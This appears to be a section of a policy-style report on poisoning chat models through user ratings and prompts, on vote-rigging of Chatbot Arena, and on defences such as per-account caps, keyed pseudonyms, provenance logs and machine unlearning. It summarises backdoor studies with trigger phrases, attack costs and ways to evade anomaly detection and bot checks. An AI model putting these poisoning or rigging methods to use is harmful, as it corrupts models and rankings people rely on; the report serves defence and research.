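How hard it is to poison a model through ratings depends largely on whether the attacker needs a certain share of the training data or just a certain number of examples. If a product collects 12 million ratings a week, as estimated earlier, a 10% share would require 1.2 million dishonest ratings every week. If a few hundred ratings were enough, one person could submit them in a few days.

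The best evidence for a fixed number comes from research on poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data. The documents taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish after a certain phrase.

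The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the stage where ratings are used. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests and added poisoned examples in which it complied when the request contained a trigger. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

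This weakens the argument that scale alone makes a chat product safe, but it doesn't show that 250 thumbs-up ratings could change ChatGPT. The attacker in these experiments wrote the poisoned text in full. Using a trigger phrase also favours the attacker, since ordinary text presumably contains little that contradicts it. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

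Ratings give an attacker less precise control over a model than text does. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains that preferences affect the trained model less directly, and less predictably, than the rewards an attacker might tamper with in other kinds of reinforcement learning. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues worked out mathematically how many false preferences an attacker would need to make a model behave in a chosen way. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports that they proved an attacker who adds new comparisons to the data may need a large number of them. It also lists several experiments in which preference poisoning succeeded, so the proof doesn't rule out the attack.

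An attacker would also have to get ratings through the company's selection of data. Suppose a company draws a million ratings at random from the 12 million it receives in a week. Only about one in 12 of the attacker's ratings would be selected, so getting 250 into the sample would take about 3,000. If the company drew its million from a whole year of ratings, it would take about 156,000. One determined person could submit 3,000 ratings in a week, but 156,000 would require many accounts or a lot of automation.

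### Attacks that don't need ratings

A company that ignored thumbs ratings could still be open to poisoning if it trained on users' prompts. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who submits malicious prompts without rating anything. The attacker looks for prompts that produce toxic answers which the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Reinforcement learning then teaches the language model to be toxic whenever a chosen word appears, in this case the name of a political figure.

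Chen and colleagues poisoned 1% of the prompts used to train a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The model's answers were 26.5% to 226.9% more toxic when the prompt contained a particular name than when it didn't, depending on how they made the malicious prompts. The larger percentage is high partly because the average toxicity score was low without the name, at 0.078, compared with 0.254 with it. The reward models were fairly simple classifiers of toxicity or sentiment, and a large company's might be harder to fool.

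They estimate that such an attack would take only 2 to 10 people. The estimate is based on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI had about 38 prompts per user. It assumes that 4,000 to 20,000 prompts were used for training. Supplying 1% of a million prompts would take around 270 people contributing at the same rate, which is still possible for an organised group but a much larger effort.

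Users could also manipulate a model through their typed replies, if it is trained on them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes training a model directly on what people write after each answer, without using thumbs ratings. The paper acknowledges that the method can't by itself tell a well-meant reply from a hostile one.

Poisoning can work without changing the model's weights. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) examines systems that use feedback to edit a file of written instructions, which the model follows in later tasks. Poisoned feedback can add a harmful rule to that file.

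### Hostile users in real products

Users of public chatbots can behave badly without trying to change the model. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Paid workers judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality, for example off-topic, nonsensical or rude. They considered 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, rude or inappropriate. These figures don't measure how many people gave the bot dishonest ratings.

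Ju and colleagues studied dishonest ratings by training a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. When every user was honest, the model misclassified 4% of test messages. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%. Filtering out users and individual labels that looked suspicious lowered it to 12%.

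The filter failed against subtler trolls, who submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and always labelled them safe. These trolls raised the error rate to 21%, and filtering raised it further, to 28%. A determined attacker would probably behave more like them than like someone who flips labels at random. The simulation used only 200 training messages, and half its users were trolls, which won't be true of a real product. It still shows that a defence that works well against crude attackers can increase errors when attackers are careful.

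The clearest real case of an attack through feedback buttons comes from Gmail, where users can report that a message is or isn't spam. These reports help train the filter. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spam groups report huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". At least four large attempts took place between late November 2017 and early 2018.

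Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, didn't say whether any of them worked. He also described a campaign in which users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app, so money isn't the only motive. He advised assuming that "any feedback mechanism will be weaponized".

That seems a sensible assumption for chat products too, but spammers have some advantages over someone trying to poison a chatbot. A spam filter makes one simple decision, and a spammer profits directly from changing that decision. Spammers can also send a test message to see whether the attack is working. Someone rating ChatGPT's answers would have to wait for a new model, perhaps for months, without knowing whether the ratings had been used to train it.

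Planting posts online can be an easier way to influence what chatbots tell people than rating their answers. Some AI research tools search the web while they answer, so a planted post can affect them immediately. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements say people are already trying this. A supplement seller has little reason to spend months rating answers if a few forum posts might have the same effect.

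Organised groups hold sets of ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster that the company banned, probably run from China, which used ChatGPT to write social media posts criticising American data centres. The report covers the posts, not the accounts' ratings. No ratings attack is known, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because outsiders have almost no way of detecting it.

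### What companies could reply

Hilel and colleagues told major providers about their findings before publishing, and they acknowledge that private filters may already block the attack. A company could make a good case that its models are safer than the experiment suggests.

The company could argue that hostile ratings would be a tiny share of the total. Souly and colleagues' results make this less reassuring, but nobody has shown that their fixed number of poisoned documents applies to ratings. To judge the argument, an outsider would need to know how many ratings go into a training round and how the company picks them.

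A stronger reply is that ratings are rarely the only influence on a model. Zephyr learned from thumbs alone, with no separate reward for accuracy or safety. At Meta, Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs only to rank answers that a model had already written. An attacker would have to fool the predictor, and the false claim would also have to appear among the candidate answers, which is unlikely for an invented animal. The protection is weaker if the company takes its training prompts from user conversations, as Meta did, because the attacker's own prompts could draw out the claim. A mixture of signals can also go wrong without an attack, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o.

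Filtering the data may not stop this manipulation. Han and colleagues found that filtering barely helped with the adversarial feedback in Meta AI's data, and the BlenderBot simulation shows how a filter can fail against careful trolls. Filters could still catch some attempts, because conversations designed to plant a claim may look odd, and hundreds of similar ones should stand out. A company also has a fair reason to keep its filters secret, since attackers could learn from a published rule what to avoid.

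Outsiders can check very little of this. They can repeat the experiments on open models and question a released chatbot about a claim they suspect someone has planted, but a wrong answer wouldn't show that ratings caused it. The model might have picked up the error from a web page or made it up, and Zephyr preferred about a third of the false headlines before any poisoning. A researcher could try using ratings to plant a harmless invented fact in a real product, though this would mean tampering with a service that other people use. If the fact never appeared, the researcher couldn't tell whether the company had filtered out the ratings, outweighed them with other signals or never trained on them.

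The companies could run a much better test themselves. They could add simulated hostile ratings to a copy of their training data, train an unreleased model on it, and publish how many ratings it took to change the model's open-ended answers. They could do this without naming their filters or exposing any user's conversation.

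## Verifying raters and limiting each one's influence

Feedback poisoning is easier when one person can submit any number of ratings under any number of names. A company can check who is rating, limit how much each account counts, and look for ratings that seem dishonest. Researchers have measured how well such controls work on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by users' votes. Nobody seems to have published a similar test for thumbs ratings in a chat product.

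### Rate limits and caps

A rate limit restricts how many ratings an account can submit in a given period, such as 20 a day. A per-account cap restricts how many of an account's ratings the company counts in a training round. An attacker can get around both with a Sybil attack, which uses many accounts so that each is counted as a different person.

Suppose the attacker has k accounts, the cap is c, and other users contribute N honest ratings. The attacker's share of all the ratings is then at most:

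kc / (N + kc)

If an attacker controls 50 accounts, each capped at 5 ratings, and honest users submit a million ratings, the attacker supplies 250 ratings, or 0.025% of the total. The attacker would need about 2,000 accounts to reach 1%.

That is reassuring only if poisoning depends on the attacker's share. Hilel and colleagues argue that it depends mainly on the absolute number of hostile ratings. If they are right, a company can't rely on a large N and has to keep kc small.

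| Cap per account | Accounts needed for 250 ratings | Accounts needed for a 1% share, with a million honest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 10,102 |
| 5 | 50 | 2,021 |
| 20 | 13 | 506 |
| 100 | 3 | 102 |

The 250 figure comes from the poisoning experiments on small models and isn't a threshold for the much larger models behind commercial chat products. Even for small models, Hilel and colleagues found a statistically significant effect from 100 hostile ratings, which would take only 20 accounts if each were capped at 5 ratings.

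A rate limit without a cap achieves much less. At 20 ratings a day, a single account can submit 250 ratings in 13 days. If the company trains a new model every three months, that account could submit 1,800 before the next one. Rate limits are more useful against sudden floods of ratings, because they give staff time to notice.

The cap's effect also depends on whether the company applies it before or after sampling. In the earlier example, the company trains on one in 12 of a week's ratings, so an attacker had to submit about 3,000 to get 250 into training. If the company samples first and then keeps up to five ratings per account, the attacker can do this with 50 accounts that submit 60 ratings each. If it applies the cap before sampling, the attacker needs about 600 accounts.

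Caps also discard honest ratings. Someone who uses a chatbot all day at work might give hundreds of careful ratings, and a cap of 5 would remove nearly all of them. Losing these ratings makes N smaller, so an attacker needs fewer accounts. If the cap removed 40% of the million honest ratings, an attacker would need about 1,200 accounts instead of 2,000 for a 1% share.

Chatbot Arena data suggest that a low cap on votes per user would affect a minority of people. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.67 million votes from about 477,000 users, an average of 3.5 each. With that average, a cap of 5 would leave at least half of the users unaffected, and probably far more. The paper suggests basing a limit on ordinary users' activity, for example at the median, but that could restrict almost half of honest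 users.

A gentler option is to give each additional rating from an account less weight. If an account's total weight grew with the square root of its ratings, 100 ratings would count as 10. Frequent raters would keep some extra influence, but an attacker could reach a weight of 250 with 25 accounts that each submitted 100 ratings.

A cap on all ratings also does little to protect subjects that few people ask about. If a small firm is the subject of only 500 honest ratings, 250 hostile ones make up a third of the ratings about it, no matter how many ratings other subjects receive.

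### Checking who is behind an account

Requiring people to log in lets the company link ratings from the same account and cap their combined influence. A login alone does little against a Sybil attack, in which one person uses many accounts, because anyone can create several email addresses. Phone and payment checks make each extra account more expensive.

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack by adding up the cost of the accounts, each action and any preparation. If a rented phone number costs $2, 50 verified accounts would cost $100. If the company trained only on ratings from subscribers who pay $20 a month, 50 accounts would cost $1,000. Either sum might deter a prankster but not a business that hopes to profit from the attack. Without a cap on each account's influence, an attacker needs only one account, so verification hardly raises the cost.

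These checks also exclude some people, such as those who share a phone or have no number of their own. A payment check would exclude everyone on a free plan, so the model would learn from people who can afford a subscription, and they may want different things from it. The checks also reduce privacy, because a phone number or bank card links a real person to a rated conversation, which might be about an illness or a marriage. Huang and colleagues warn that people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous.

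Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to give each person exactly one credential, which they can use without revealing their name. World, formerly Worldcoin, does this by scanning people's irises to check that they haven't already enrolled. A scheme that worked perfectly would limit a lone attacker to one account, but the attacker could still pay 50 people to rate, or rent their credentials. It also wouldn't stop a real person from rating dishonestly.

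An iris scan also seems a lot to ask of someone who only wants to report a bad answer. A company could let everyone rate answers but train only on ratings from verified users, and have staff use the rest to find faults. But people who distrust verification schemes would then have no say in how the model learns.

Bot detection checks whether a rater is a person or a script, but not who the person is. The company looks for signs of a script, or makes users solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) describes an October 2024 test in which the researchers used a script to send 100 prompts to Chatbot Arena and submit votes. They voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking, and the script got past the site's bot checks from Cloudflare and Google.

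CAPTCHAs make a large attack harder, but attackers can pay services to solve them. They help even less against a small attack, because one person spending a minute on each rating could submit 250 by hand in just over four hours.

### How many votes it takes to move a model

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, using a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model, and publishes a ranking. The studies below measure how false votes change this ranking. In a chat product, their findings apply most closely to an A/B test between two finished models, because they don't show how the same number of false ratings would change a model's weights.

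Huang and colleagues first found that simple software could identify which model had written an answer by counting the words in it, with about 95% accuracy for most models. They then used the site's real votes to simulate an attacker who voted for a chosen model whenever it appeared.

| Change in rank | False votes needed | Prompts the attacker had to send |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
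| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker had to send far more prompts than votes because the chosen model rarely came up. Without defences, one account could send all the prompts and votes, and the main expense was about $440 to prepare the software. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, an attacker would need 450 accounts to move a model from 2nd to 1st.

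Huang and colleagues also suggest rejecting repeated prompts or giving them less weight. The attacker would then have to prepare the software for each new prompt, at about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. This is the most expensive obstacle they describe, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who could recognise the model in another way, such as by a hidden watermark in its text.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can use prompts that would otherwise be wasted because the chosen model isn't in the comparison. A model's rank depends on its competitors' scores, so the attacker can still help it by voting against a close rival. In simulations where the attacker always knew which models had written the answers, 20,000 false votes of this kind raised models by about ten places on average. Voting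 only when the chosen model appeared raised them by four. The paper reports that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank.

More honest votes help protect a ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation on about 100,000 votes from the site. Many models could be moved up two or three places with under 2,000 false votes, and the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. The attacker's share of the data therefore matters on a leaderboard, unlike in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, probably because honest votes on the same models directly offset false ones.

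Newly added models are easier targets because they have few votes. Arena (2026) lists a model once its score is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes. An attacker who added 100 false votes to 1,000 honest ones would supply 9% of the total. Voters also tend to be shown new models more often. In Zhao and colleagues' test, about a fifth of the answers came from two related models whose developer released them two days later.

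### Looking for dishonest raters

Anomaly detection means looking for accounts that behave differently from ordinary users. Huang and colleagues propose a statistical test for this. The site uses past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary user would be to cast the same votes as the account. It then simulates many ordinary users and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a voting record at least as unlikely.

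The test catches attackers who promote one model and otherwise vote at random. An attacker can avoid it by voting in line with the public ranking in all other comparisons, as ordinary users tend to do. The site could publish a slightly wrong ranking to expose anyone who copied it, but this would also mislead honest readers.

Min and colleagues tried this kind of test against their own attack. When about 20% of the attacker's votes were honest, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. They also tried suspending users who made the same choice many times in a row. This cut the gain by 80% for attackers who always abstained when their model was absent, but those attackers could avoid suspension by varying their votes.

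A chat company doesn't publish how its users rate, which gives attackers less to copy. But it also has less basis for comparing one user's ratings with another's, because almost every ChatGPT answer has only one reader, whereas Arena's voters all judge the same models.

Weighting by track record gives more influence to people whose earlier ratings agreed with experts or with other users. It reduces the effect of careless raters and of an attacker's new accounts. A patient attacker can get around it by rating recipes honestly for a few months and then promoting a false claim about a bank.

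Giving less weight to raters who disagree with the majority can also penalise honest people. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students who cared about the work, gave them unlimited time, and had them compare answers to open-ended questions such as how to improve education. On most measures, the students agreed little more than they would have by chance, and sometimes less. A company that discounted such disagreement would often be penalising differences in taste.

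A company that weights raters by their track record has to link each rater's ratings over time. This is hard to combine with de-linking, unless the company calculates each rater's weight before it removes the account identifier.

### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation means combining ratings so that a small hostile group can't change the result much. The median is a simple example. If five people score an answer 7, 7, 8, 8 and 0, the average is 6 but the median is 7. A chat company can rarely do this with thumbs because most answers have only one rating.

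The company could take a median at a later stage. Suppose it divides its users at random into 200 groups and trains a separate user-signal model on each group's ratings. It then scores a new answer by taking the median of the 200 predictions. An attacker with 50 accounts can corrupt at most 50 models, however many ratings each account submits. If all 50 models predict an absurdly high score for the attacker's answer, the median moves only from the middle of the other 150 predictions to about two-thirds of the way up.

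This protection is expensive because the company has to train and run 200 models. Each model learns from only 0.5% of the users, so it would have little data on subjects that few people rate. The method also stops working once the attacker has enough accounts to corrupt half the groups, so the company still needs to limit k.

On leaderboards, researchers have tested simpler methods with mixed results. Min and colleagues discarded votes in which a model lost to one that it usually beats. Even with the strictest filter they tried, their attack raised a model by six or seven places. Such a filter also discards honest votes for the weaker model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that losing a few votes can change which models rank highest, and that rankings on platforms for vision, web design and search are similarly fragile.

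Fleisig and colleagues changed the ranking formula to give more weight to wins by strong models. This was meant to counter developers who enter copies of other models to help their own, which is a Sybil attack by candidates instead of voters. The largest possible gain fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

### What Arena changed

Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to Chatbot Arena in August 2024, and Min and colleagues followed in September. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and a method for finding malicious users. Zhao and colleagues add that it limited daily votes from each IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. But attackers can switch addresses, and everyone in an office or university may share one.

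The site's developers worked with Huang and colleagues on further defences, including logins and another bot check from Google. They said at the time that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which the site has since replaced, listed Sybil attacks as a concern and described plans for statistical defences and optional logins.

Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) now allows each person only one account. It also forbids automated access, payment for votes, and "false, misleading, excessive, or bad-faith votes". People can use parts of the site without an account, but the terms don't specify whether they can vote without one. The terms also don't define "excessive", and Arena's *FAQ* invites people to submit as many votes as they like. These rules give Arena grounds to remove false votes, but they don't show that it can find them.

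Arena now discloses less about its checks than it once did. LMSYS (2024), the research group that helped start the site, promised to make its method for identifying anomalous users public. Arena's April 2026 policy doesn't mention checks on voters. LMArena had also promised to release every vote behind the public ranking from July 2025, but Arena now promises to release only part of its data. Publishing all the votes would help outsiders look for manipulation, but it would also show attackers how ordinary people vote.

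### What chat companies disclose

OpenAI's terms forbid users to get around its rate limits, and Anthropic's consumer terms forbid most access by bots and scripts. These are general rules, and neither company seems to have explained how it applies them to ratings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also don't seem to have said publicly whether they cap the ratings from one account, give some raters more weight, or require any extra check before training on a rating. Outsiders therefore can't put real numbers into the formula for an attacker's share.

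Meta's researchers have published a little more. Han and colleagues recommend choosing a user signal that is plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction, but they don't list resistance to manipulation as a criterion. Nie and colleagues mention "extensive filtering" of user signals but don't describe any check on raters. They list a cap of 3% of training conversations for each AI character but no cap for each user.

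The companies may well have controls that they don't describe. But the case for keeping filters secret doesn't extend to caps, because an attacker who knows that each account is capped at 5 ratings still needs 50 accounts to submit 250 ratings that count. A company could publish its cap, and the share of its ratings that come from the most active 1% of accounts, without helping attackers much.

### Sincere users who coordinate

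Suppose a patients' association for a rare illness believes that a chatbot gives outdated advice about exercise. It asks its 2,000 members to put their own questions to the chatbot and press thumbs-down if they see that advice. Each member uses their own account, rates honestly and submits 5 ratings, the most the cap allows. Their 10,000 ratings are only 1% of a training round with a million other ratings, but if other users have rated 300 answers about the illness, the members supply 97% of the ratings on it.

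Logins, personhood checks, bot detection and caps would let these ratings through. Anomaly detection might flag them because they arrive together and concern one subject, but discarding them could lose the best-informed feedback the company has on the illness. A group that sincerely believed a false claim about vaccines could organise in the same way, so neither sincerity nor coordination reliably shows whether a group is right.

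Fleisig and colleagues show how much people can change a ranking using only honest votes. They added real votes from comparisons in whichever language favored a particular model. Extra votes from Hungarian prompts raised the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, and for some models 500 extra votes were enough to change the rank. The researchers suggest sorting prompts into groups and weighting each group equally, so that a large number of prompts in one language can't dominate the ranking.

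A chat company could adapt this by limiting each subject's weight in the ratings to its normal share of conversations. The patients' campaign would then have little effect on answers about other subjects, but its members would still supply 97% of the ratings on their illness. The company would do better to treat the campaign as a report of a possible error and ask doctors to check the advice. On a question of politics or taste, which no expert can settle, it could show the same answers to a random sample of users and see how many share the group's view.

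## Recording where ratings go and removing them later

When a company decides some ratings were dishonest, or a user asks it to delete a conversation she rated, the company has to find the ratings and work out which models it trained on them. To do this, it needs a provenance record, which is a log of where each rating came from, what permission the company has to hold it, which datasets include it, and which models were trained on it.

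### What the record has to hold

The company should be able to tell from the record whether it was allowed to use the rating, which models the rating affected, and whether it can still withdraw the rating. The example below is an invented record for the thumbs-down in the medical-letter case.

| Field | Sample entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 80412 | All three |
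| Time of click | 3 March 2026, 18:42 | Permission |
| Product and plan | Consumer app, free plan | Permission |
| Model that answered | Chat 7.2 | Effect |
| Rating and content stored | Thumbs-down, 13 exchanges, uploaded letter left out | Permission |
| Notice shown | Feedback form, version 14 | Permission |
| Training opt-out at the click | On | Permission |
| Rater key | 9f3c… | Withdrawal |
| Filters passed | Age check; name removal; health filter version 3, two messages removed | Permission |
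| Dataset | March ratings, version 2 | Effect, withdrawal |
| Training runs | Signal model run 118, then chat model run 41 | Effect, withdrawal |
| Released model | Chat 7.3 | Effect |

The company fills in the first eight rows when the user clicks. It should save the version of the notice, not just a "yes", because companies reword their notices. It should also record the opt-out setting at the time of the click, because the setting can change, and without that record nobody can tell later whether the company relied on its ordinary permission or on the exception for ratings. These records preserve the facts a court would need to decide whether the click was valid consent, but they don't settle the question.

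Each filter then adds its name, version and result to the log. If staff later discover that version 3 of the health filter missed blood-test results, they can find every conversation it let through. When a filter removes messages, the log should record how many it removed but not their text, so that the company doesn't store a user's diagnosis in one more place.

Next, the company gathers the surviving conversations into a dataset and freezes it as version 2. It saves a list of the record numbers and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. If the woman withdraws her rating, the company makes version 3 without it. It keeps the old list, so it can still tell that version 2 contained her conversation.

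Each training run logs the dataset version it used, the checkpoint (saved weights) it started from, and the checkpoint it produced. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of this field, also suggests logging epochs, or passes through the data, so that auditors can check the record.

Storing the records is easy. At one kilobyte each, the 12 million weekly ratings estimated earlier would take up about 620 gigabytes a year. Tracing each rating through the datasets and models it feeds into is harder, because developers build datasets out of other datasets. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) reports that they often treat the data used after pretraining as isolated collections and overlook these connections. In the sample record, the woman's rating trained a user-signal model, which then scored answers for Chat 7.3, the model that the public uses. A log that stopped at the user-signal model would not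 show the rating's connection to Chat 7.3.

### What de-linking costs

De-linking a rating from the user's account protects the rater from curious or careless staff. But if the company keeps no way to restore the link, it can no longer do several things that depend on knowing who gave the rating.

A company that has de-linked ratings from users can't easily delete a rating on request, because it no longer knows which one belongs to the person asking. The GDPR makes some allowance for a company that can't identify someone in its data, but the person can supply extra information, such as a few sentences from the chat. Staff could then search for the text, but they would see the person's name and conversation together, which de-linking was meant to prevent.

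A per-account cap works only if the company applies it before de-linking ratings from accounts. If the company later combines ratings from several months, it can't tell whether 100 of them came from one enthusiastic user. An attacker's 250 ratings also look as if they came from 250 different people, so finding one doesn't help the company find the rest.

### A keyed pseudonym held by a separate team

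A company could replace the account identifier with a code that only a separate team can trace back. The team computes it like this:

rater key = HMAC(secret, account number + training round)

HMAC is a standard function that turns its inputs, including a secret key, into a short code. The same inputs always give the same code, but nobody can feasibly compute it without the key. An ordinary hash would be weaker, since staff with a list of account numbers could hash each one and look for a match.

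When the woman asks for deletion, the key team recomputes her code for each training round and passes the codes to the training staff, who delete the matching records without learning her name. To apply a cap, the training staff count how often each code appears. If they suspect an attack, they send the codes involved to the key team, which checks whether the accounts share a payment card or an internet address and returns the codes for those accounts' other ratings.

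| | Account identifier kept | Fully de-linked | Keyed pseudonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can training staff look up the rater? | Yes | No | Only with the key team's help |
| Can the company delete on request? | Yes | Only by searching the text | Yes, while it keeps the secret |
| Can it cap ratings per account? | Yes | Only before de-linking | Yes, within a training round |
| Can it trace an attacker's other ratings? | Yes | No | Yes, with the key team's help |

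The conversation itself remains the biggest exposure. No code hides a name or a hospital number that the filters missed.

The code also links one person's ratings to each other. One conversation might mention a town, another an employer and a third an illness, and together they could identify the person even if none would alone. Including the training round in the formula limits this because each user gets a new code every round, but it would help little at a company that trains once a year.

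The key team works for the same company, so an executive could order it to identify a critic, and a court could order the company to do so. A thief who stole the secret and the list of accounts could re-identify every rater at once. An outside trustee could hold the secret instead, though this would slow deletions and investigations. The company should also destroy the secret for each round once it has deleted that round's conversations.

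Even so, for ratings that a company intends to train on, a keyed pseudonym seems better than full de-linking, which suits ratings that the company only counts.

### Why deletion doesn't change a trained model

Each training example slightly adjusts the model's weights. The weights contain no separate entry for that example, so deleting the stored conversation doesn't change them. *DebugLM* (2026) explains that the explicit link to the data is lost once training has compressed the data into the weights. The paper proposes teaching a model to report tags for the data it learned from, but a company would have to do this during training.

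Anthropic tells consumers that deleting a chat or turning off the training setting doesn't remove the data from training runs already in progress or from models it has already trained.

How much of one rating remains in a model varies. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe a memorisation score, which compares models trained with and without a given example:

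memorisation = P(correct answer, trained with the example) − P(correct answer, trained without it)

If models trained on the woman's conversation completed her hospital number 30% of the time, and models trained without it never did, the score would be 0.3. Her complaint about the directions would probably score close to zero, because many other people's ratings would have a similar effect on the model. Unusual examples tend to score higher, and identifying details are usually unusual. A company can't measure this for every rating, because it would have to train models with and without each one. A provenance record therefore shows which training runs included a rating, but gives little indication of how much the rating changed the resulting models.

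### Retraining and rollback

Retraining without the rating removes its influence most reliably. For fine-tuned models, *RapidUn* (2025) describes going back to a clean checkpoint, dropping the unwanted examples and fine-tuning again on the rest, so the company doesn't have to repeat pretraining. In the sample case, the company would retrain the user-signal model without record 80412 and then repeat run 41 with the retrained model.

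A company is unlikely to do this for one thumbs-down. It could instead collect deletion requests and leave those ratings out of the next model it was going to train anyway. This works only if the next model starts from a checkpoint older than the ratings. If the company continues training from Chat 7.3, the ratings' influence carries over, even though they no longer appear in any dataset. The same can happen if it trains the new model on answers that Chat 7.3 wrote.

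Rollback means putting an earlier version back into service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It is fast and removes the influence of every rating used since that version, but users also lose whatever else the update improved. Rollback doesn't help if the attack began before the earlier version was finished. To choose a safe version, the company needs records that show when the first hostile rating entered training.

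### How well machine unlearning works

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a finished model without retraining it. Under a common definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues set out, the result should be nearly indistinguishable from a model that never saw the data. For any set of possible models:

P(retraining produces one of them) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearning produces one of them) + δ

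The same must hold with retraining and unlearning swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, any outcome can be at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other.

Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for removing the effect of particular training examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour. A user who withdraws her rating is asking for untraining, and the model may rightly behave just as before if it learned the same thing from others. A company that finds only 50 of an attacker's 250 ratings needs unlearning, because the other 200 would still affect the model after those 50 were undone.

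Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning removes private details. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained a model to memorise these details, then tried to remove some of them with five unlearning methods. After one method, the model produced nonsense when asked for the postcodes. But the method worked by making the right answers very unlikely, so the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by picking the least likely letter or digit at each step.

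Doing this requires access to the probabilities inside the model, which an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have but a thief with a copy of the weights would. Tuning directly on thumbs-down ratings also makes an answer less likely, so if a criticised answer contained private information, the tuning might hide the information without erasing it, though nobody seems to have tested this on ratings.

The result of unlearning also depends on the order in which a model saw its training data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets, changing only when each model saw the safety data. They then unlearned that data in the same way every time. With one method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's log-probability for the unlearned answers fell by 14.9 when the safety data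 had come first but by only 2.9 when it had come last. The effect on a maths test also differed by over 20% between orderings.

Two models that learned from the same data can therefore differ after the same unlearning, in which case they can't both match the retrained model. Yu and colleagues proved a version of this for simple linear models and unlearning methods that use only the data being removed. Their result leaves open whether methods that also use the remaining data do better. Recently learned data was usually the slowest to unlearn, which suggests that ratings would be slow to unlearn too, because preference tuning comes late in training.

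In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods for removing the effects of poisoned data. Although the researchers identified all the poisoned examples for them, no method could undo every kind of attack tried on image classifiers and language models. The researchers saw some promise in the methods but concluded that they currently offer little benefit over retraining.

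A real company would rarely find every hostile rating. In the experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1% of the training data, and even retraining failed when the researchers removed only 80% of the manipulated examples. One unlearning method removed a particular backdoor when only 10% of them had been identified, so a partial list is sometimes useful. But *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods get worse rapidly when less than 80% is identified. This is the strongest practical argument against full de-linking, since a company that can't connect an attacker's ratings is unlikely to find 80% of them.

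Companies could also believe that unlearning had worked when it hadn't. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) reports that seven standard measures often overestimated its success on three models, including the Zephyr model that Hilel and colleagues poisoned with ratings. According to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a model can pass the usual tests and still reveal information it was meant to forget when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role.

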